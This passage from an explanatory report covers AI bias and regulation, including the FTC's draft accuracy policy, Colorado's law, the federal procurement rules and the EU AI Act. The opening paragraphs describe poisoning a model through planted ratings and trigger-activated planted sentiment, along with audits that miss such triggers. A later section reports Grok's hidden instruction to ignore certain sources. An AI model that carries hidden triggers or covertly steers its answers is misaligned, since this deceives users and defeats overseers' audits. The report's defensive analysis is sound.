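There is little public evidence on how well companies can detect planted ratings. The results of Hillel and colleagues suggest that developers need to find the planted ratings, for instance by looking for accounts that keep rewarding the same unusual claim, because collecting more honest ratings won't help much. Limiting the number of ratings per account would help against a single user, but as with Tay, a group could get around the limit by opening more accounts. The safest course is to keep public ratings away from factual and political questions and use them for matters such as length and layout, where a planted preference does less harm.

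Standard tests after training are a weak safeguard. In the wag experiment, the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that score would have released it. Comparing the model's answers to thousands of ordinary questions before and after each round of feedback is more likely to reveal that it has started treating wags as real.

Draganov and colleagues also ran audits in which another model questioned the trained one about its loyalties and favourites. These sometimes caught planted sentiment that every filter had missed, but they did worse when the sentiment appeared only after a trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour. A political slant that shows up in every conversation is easier to find. The tests with swapped names and parties would detect it, but the developer would need the provenance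 records to tell whether an attacker planted it or the model picked it up from ordinary text.

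## Laws on deliberate steering and on biased data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has proposed to treat a slant that a developer put into a chatbot differently from one the model picked up by accident, though the two look the same in the chatbot's answers. Under its draft policy of 1 July 2026, a company that steers its model towards undisclosed "ideological objectives" may be deceiving its customers, but a company whose model makes honest technical mistakes generally is not. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of certain systems to look for bias in their data, whatever its origin.

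### The FTC's argument

The draft, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), relies on an old law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the FTC applies this test to AI:

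1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems are designed to do what users ask faithfully and accurately, within the limits of technology and resources.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for truthful and accurate answers.
3. A company that steers the system towards an aim users didn't request, and wouldn't expect, is not delivering what it promised.
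4. If the company doesn't tell users about that aim, it may be deceiving them.

The company's reason for steering does not excuse it. The FTC gives the example of a developer who secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists other motives the FTC mentions, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers and the developer's own policy preferences.

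On this view, hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, don't break the law, though a company could still get into trouble for understating how often they occur. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC also doesn't object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

A company that wants to steer its model can stay within the law by clearly disclosing that the model puts some other aim ahead of what users asked for or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and advertising that promises the best possible answer can cancel a disclosure that users saw only once. The further the steering departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice has to be. Arnold & Porter point out that it's unclear whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed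 to comply with the law, including discrimination law.

The FTC approved the draft for publication by a vote of 2–0 and took comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not be directly binding. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding form of guidance an agency can normally give, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court in each case.

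### The conflict with Colorado

The FTC wrote the draft because President Trump told it in a December 2025 executive order to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require companies to alter "the truthful outputs of AI models". He gave Colorado's AI Act as an example.

That act, passed in 2024, would have required businesses to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to carry out impact assessments, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It never took effect. The governor signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

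The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell businesses that use such a tool about its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. Those businesses must tell people that they use the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the business must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for human review.

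If this new law had applied to Amazon's recruiting tool, a rejected applicant could have learned that a tool had influenced the decision and asked a person to review it. The applicant couldn't have demanded a new score, because the right to correct data doesn't cover predictions and scores. The law also doesn't require anyone to test a tool for bias in advance.

The FTC objects to the act's liability rule, which tells courts hearing a discrimination suit how to divide fault between the developer and the business that used the tool. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes the FTC as finding it "predictable" that a developer might then sacrifice accuracy to "so-called 'equity'" and hide the loss. The FTC concludes that complying with a state law is no defence to a charge of deception, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception, even though Congress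 never expressly said so.

The conflict looks much smaller in the text of the act. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act creates no new right for individuals to sue, and its rules on fault apply to claims under existing discrimination law. A developer isn't liable when a customer uses the tool in a way the developer never intended or advertised. The act also excludes chatbots that only answer questions or generate content, provided nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such use, so it doesn't cover such a chatbot's answers about slavery or the Vikings.

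The act doesn't require secrecy either, so a developer could adjust a hiring tool to avoid discrimination and tell its customers so. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the federal one because the threat of lawsuits pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. Arnold & Porter expect this argument, but it is much weaker than showing that a company can't obey both laws. Colorado's law may also take effect late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI, the maker of Grok, had a legal challenge pending.

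### When a developer corrects a stereotype

The FTC's line between steering and error is hard to apply to a developer who finds a learned prejudice and has to decide what to do about it. In the earlier example, past selectors gave every job applicant a fair mark, then took 3 points off everyone from group B. A program trained on those marks, without being told each applicant's group, learned to deduct 2.4 points from applicants in certain postcodes and 0.6 points from everyone else. Suppose the program otherwise judges applicants perfectly, and an engineer discovers the deductions in an audit.

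The engineer can remove the deductions or leave them in. This is the average squared error of the program's scores in each case:

| Engineer's choice | Error as a prediction of the selectors' marks | Error as a measure of fair marks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the deductions in | 1.44 | 3.06 |
| Remove them | 4.50 | 0 |

The correction roughly triples the error if accuracy means reproducing the selectors' decisions, but eliminates it if accuracy means judging applicants correctly. An employer who buys such a program presumably wants to find good employees, so under the FTC's test the engineer would be moving the program towards the customer's objective and would have no wrongdoing to admit.

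The draft's wording suggests that the FTC might see it differently. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported for Reuters that the FTC says training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers may break the law. The draft's passage about equity refers to "the loss of accuracy" that such aims "necessitate", as if fairness always reduced accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* calls this assumption false. The health-care algorithm that predicted spending is a good counterexample, since predicting illness instead made it fairer to Black patients and more useful to a hospital.

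Some corrections reduce accuracy. Removing race from the formula for estimating kidney function made its estimates less accurate, and Google's attempt to correct stereotypes in Gemini's pictures led it to generate images of Black Nazi soldiers. The only way to find out whether a correction reduces accuracy is to decide what the user wants from the system and measure how well the system provides it with and without the correction.

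Many chatbot requests provide no standard for judging whether the output is biased. A user who asks for a picture of a scientist hasn't said whether the result should reflect the American workforce, the world's scientists or an equal split between men and women. A developer who leaves the model's default unchanged is also making a choice, which is to reflect whatever the training pictures showed. Treating that default as a technical error and any change to it as an objective wrongly assumes that the training data is neutral.

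It also discourages developers from looking for stereotypes, because a developer who never looks can describe all of them as technical limitations, while one who looks and makes corrections has something to disclose. Once an audit has found the deductions, a developer who leaves them in is also making a decision. The FTC can already act if the company then advertises its product as unbiased. In January 2025 it finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had claimed without adequate evidence that its face-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

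### The case for the proposal

Users of a chatbot can't see how its maker steers it, so they can't allow for it. The FTC draft quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". In February 2025 Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that named Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Nobody who believed the advertisement would have expected that. To call the combination deceptive, the FTC would only have to compare the advertisement with the prompt, without deciding whether Musk spreads misinformation.

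The same reasoning would cover a chatbot that follows China's content rules while its maker promises American customers objective answers. Companies could still sell a progressive or conservative chatbot if they disclosed its leaning. The exemption for technical error makes sense, since no developer could promise a model that never makes mistakes.

Some of the proposal's premises have support well beyond the FTC. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds agreement across the political spectrum that consumers have the wrong expectations of generative AI, partly because of developers' own statements. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer-protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Arnold &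 Porter expects the FTC to answer free-speech objections by saying that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

### Government as judge of truth

Most critics accept that the FTC may punish false advertising, but argue that this proposal does something else. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), point in their joint comment to the FTC's earlier AI cases, such as one against a company that had claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer. That company had to stop making the claim. Under the proposal, a company that has advertised accuracy would have to build its model to fit the FTC's idea of accuracy or publish a disclaimer.

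In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), staff members at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper that puts an undisclosed ideological aim first must change its editing or carry a permanent warning. They argue that few people would call this consumer protection, and write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

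The comparison is persuasive for a chatbot's answers about history or politics, which involve the same kind of selection and emphasis as journalism. It is less persuasive for a program that scores job applicants, because the buyer can compare the scores with how well people later did the job, and discrimination law already limits what the program may do.

The objectives the FTC names are also a problem. "Equity" and correcting "historical injustices" belong to one side of a political argument, and the joint comment cites this as evidence that the FTC is singling out a viewpoint. It adds that a future Commission could use the same power to declare that a model's answers on climate science or vaccines suppress accuracy. That possibility should concern anyone who supports the proposal because they trust the present Commission.

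Disclosure doesn't remove the difficulty. American courts generally let the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial settings, such as what a product contains. But a company required to announce that it puts ideology before accuracy would be admitting to a fault it may sincerely believe it doesn't have. For example, the engineer who removed the postcode deductions would have to warn customers that the new version was biased, even though it was the only unbiased one.

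Critics also say the draft lacks evidence. Fentonmiller (2026) writes in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that it doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The joint comment notes that the draft cites no survey of what consumers expect, and that the slogans it quotes promise different things. For example, Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which is a different promise from "unfiltered".

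A vague policy can change what companies do without reaching a court. Arnold & Porter list "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" among the terms that industry will probably call undefined. A company that can't tell what would violate the policy may retrain its model to avoid an investigation. The joint comment cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case in which the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission acted unconstitutionally by sending distributors lists of books it found objectionable, even though it had no power to ban them.

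Libertarians as well as the left have raised objections. The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that state AI laws threaten free speech, but it asks the FTC to consider how its own actions affect expression too, and it prefers public education to regulation. Civil-rights groups worry instead that state law will be weakened. The ACLU (2026) objects that companies could become liable for trying to comply with state laws against discrimination.

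The three digital-rights groups suggest requiring companies to disclose facts instead of motives, for instance by publishing the system prompt. A company would only have to release existing text, without characterising its own beliefs. The groups cite research in which 89 per cent of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Publishing the prompt would deal with Grok's February instruction better than the FTC's disclaimer would, provided the published prompt was the one in use. It would not reveal a stereotype in the model's weights. Test results could, but the groups concede that current benchmarks are too unreliable to be compulsory.

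### Rules for federal purchases

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and the three groups accept that this may well make it lawful. The order requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, which includes admitting uncertainty, and to be politically neutral. To meet the second requirement, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

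The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on the order in December 2025. At a minimum, an agency must obtain four things from a vendor:

- its acceptable-use policy;
- a summary of how it trained the model, what risks the model has and how it scored in tests;
- guidance for the people who will use it;
- a way for those people to report answers that break the two principles.

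An agency that wants more information can ask how the vendor trained and instructed the model, what the results of tests for bias were, and how other companies changed the model before the government received it. The order lets vendors disclose their ideological judgements by sharing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and directs agencies to avoid requiring a model's weights where practicable. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

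These are mostly requests for documents, and a vendor can answer them without admitting to an ideological bias. They also give an agency something to check, which the FTC's disclaimer wouldn't. But the order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as objectionable concepts, and a vendor that has tested its model for racial stereotypes may wonder whether describing those tests will help or hurt its bid. The order could affect ordinary users too, because a company may prefer to maintain one model for all its customers.

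### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies whether or not a developer meant to bias a system. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include selecting job applicants, deciding who gets into a school or university, and rating people's creditworthiness. The Act would cover an admissions program like the one at St George's and most tools that rank résumés.

Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The engineer who found the postcode deductions would therefore have a duty to address them if they amounted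 to unlawful discrimination. The Act provides a standard for bias, which the FTC's draft largely lacks, but that standard comes from discrimination law and has little to do with political bias in chatbots.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool marks down people with career breaks, and the employer hires fewer of them as a result. If the tool then learns from the records of those it helped to select, those records will contain less evidence each round that the penalty was a mistake.

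The same article covers data poisoning. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or any pre-trained components they build on. But requiring a defence doesn't ensure that an effective one exists, and the defences in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments were unreliable, so in practice developers must make a reasonable effort and document it.

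These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies would follow to comply weren't ready in time.

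Everyday chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk rules. A system is high-risk if it is intended to influence how people vote, but probably not if it just happens to favour a party. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. They must also keep documentation for regulators, including any methods they used to detect biases in the data.

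The Omnibus also widens an exception that lets companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Audits for ethnic bias often depend on records of people's ethnicity, but EU privacy law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems when the data was strictly necessary for this purpose. The amendment extends the exception to businesses that use those systems and to other AI systems and models, but the data must still be strictly necessary.

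The safeguards are still strict. Before using sensitive data to correct bias, a company must establish that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough. It must restrict who can see the sensitive data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The deletion rule suits a single correction better than repeated audits, because a company that tests every new version of a hiring tool may have to collect the same data again.
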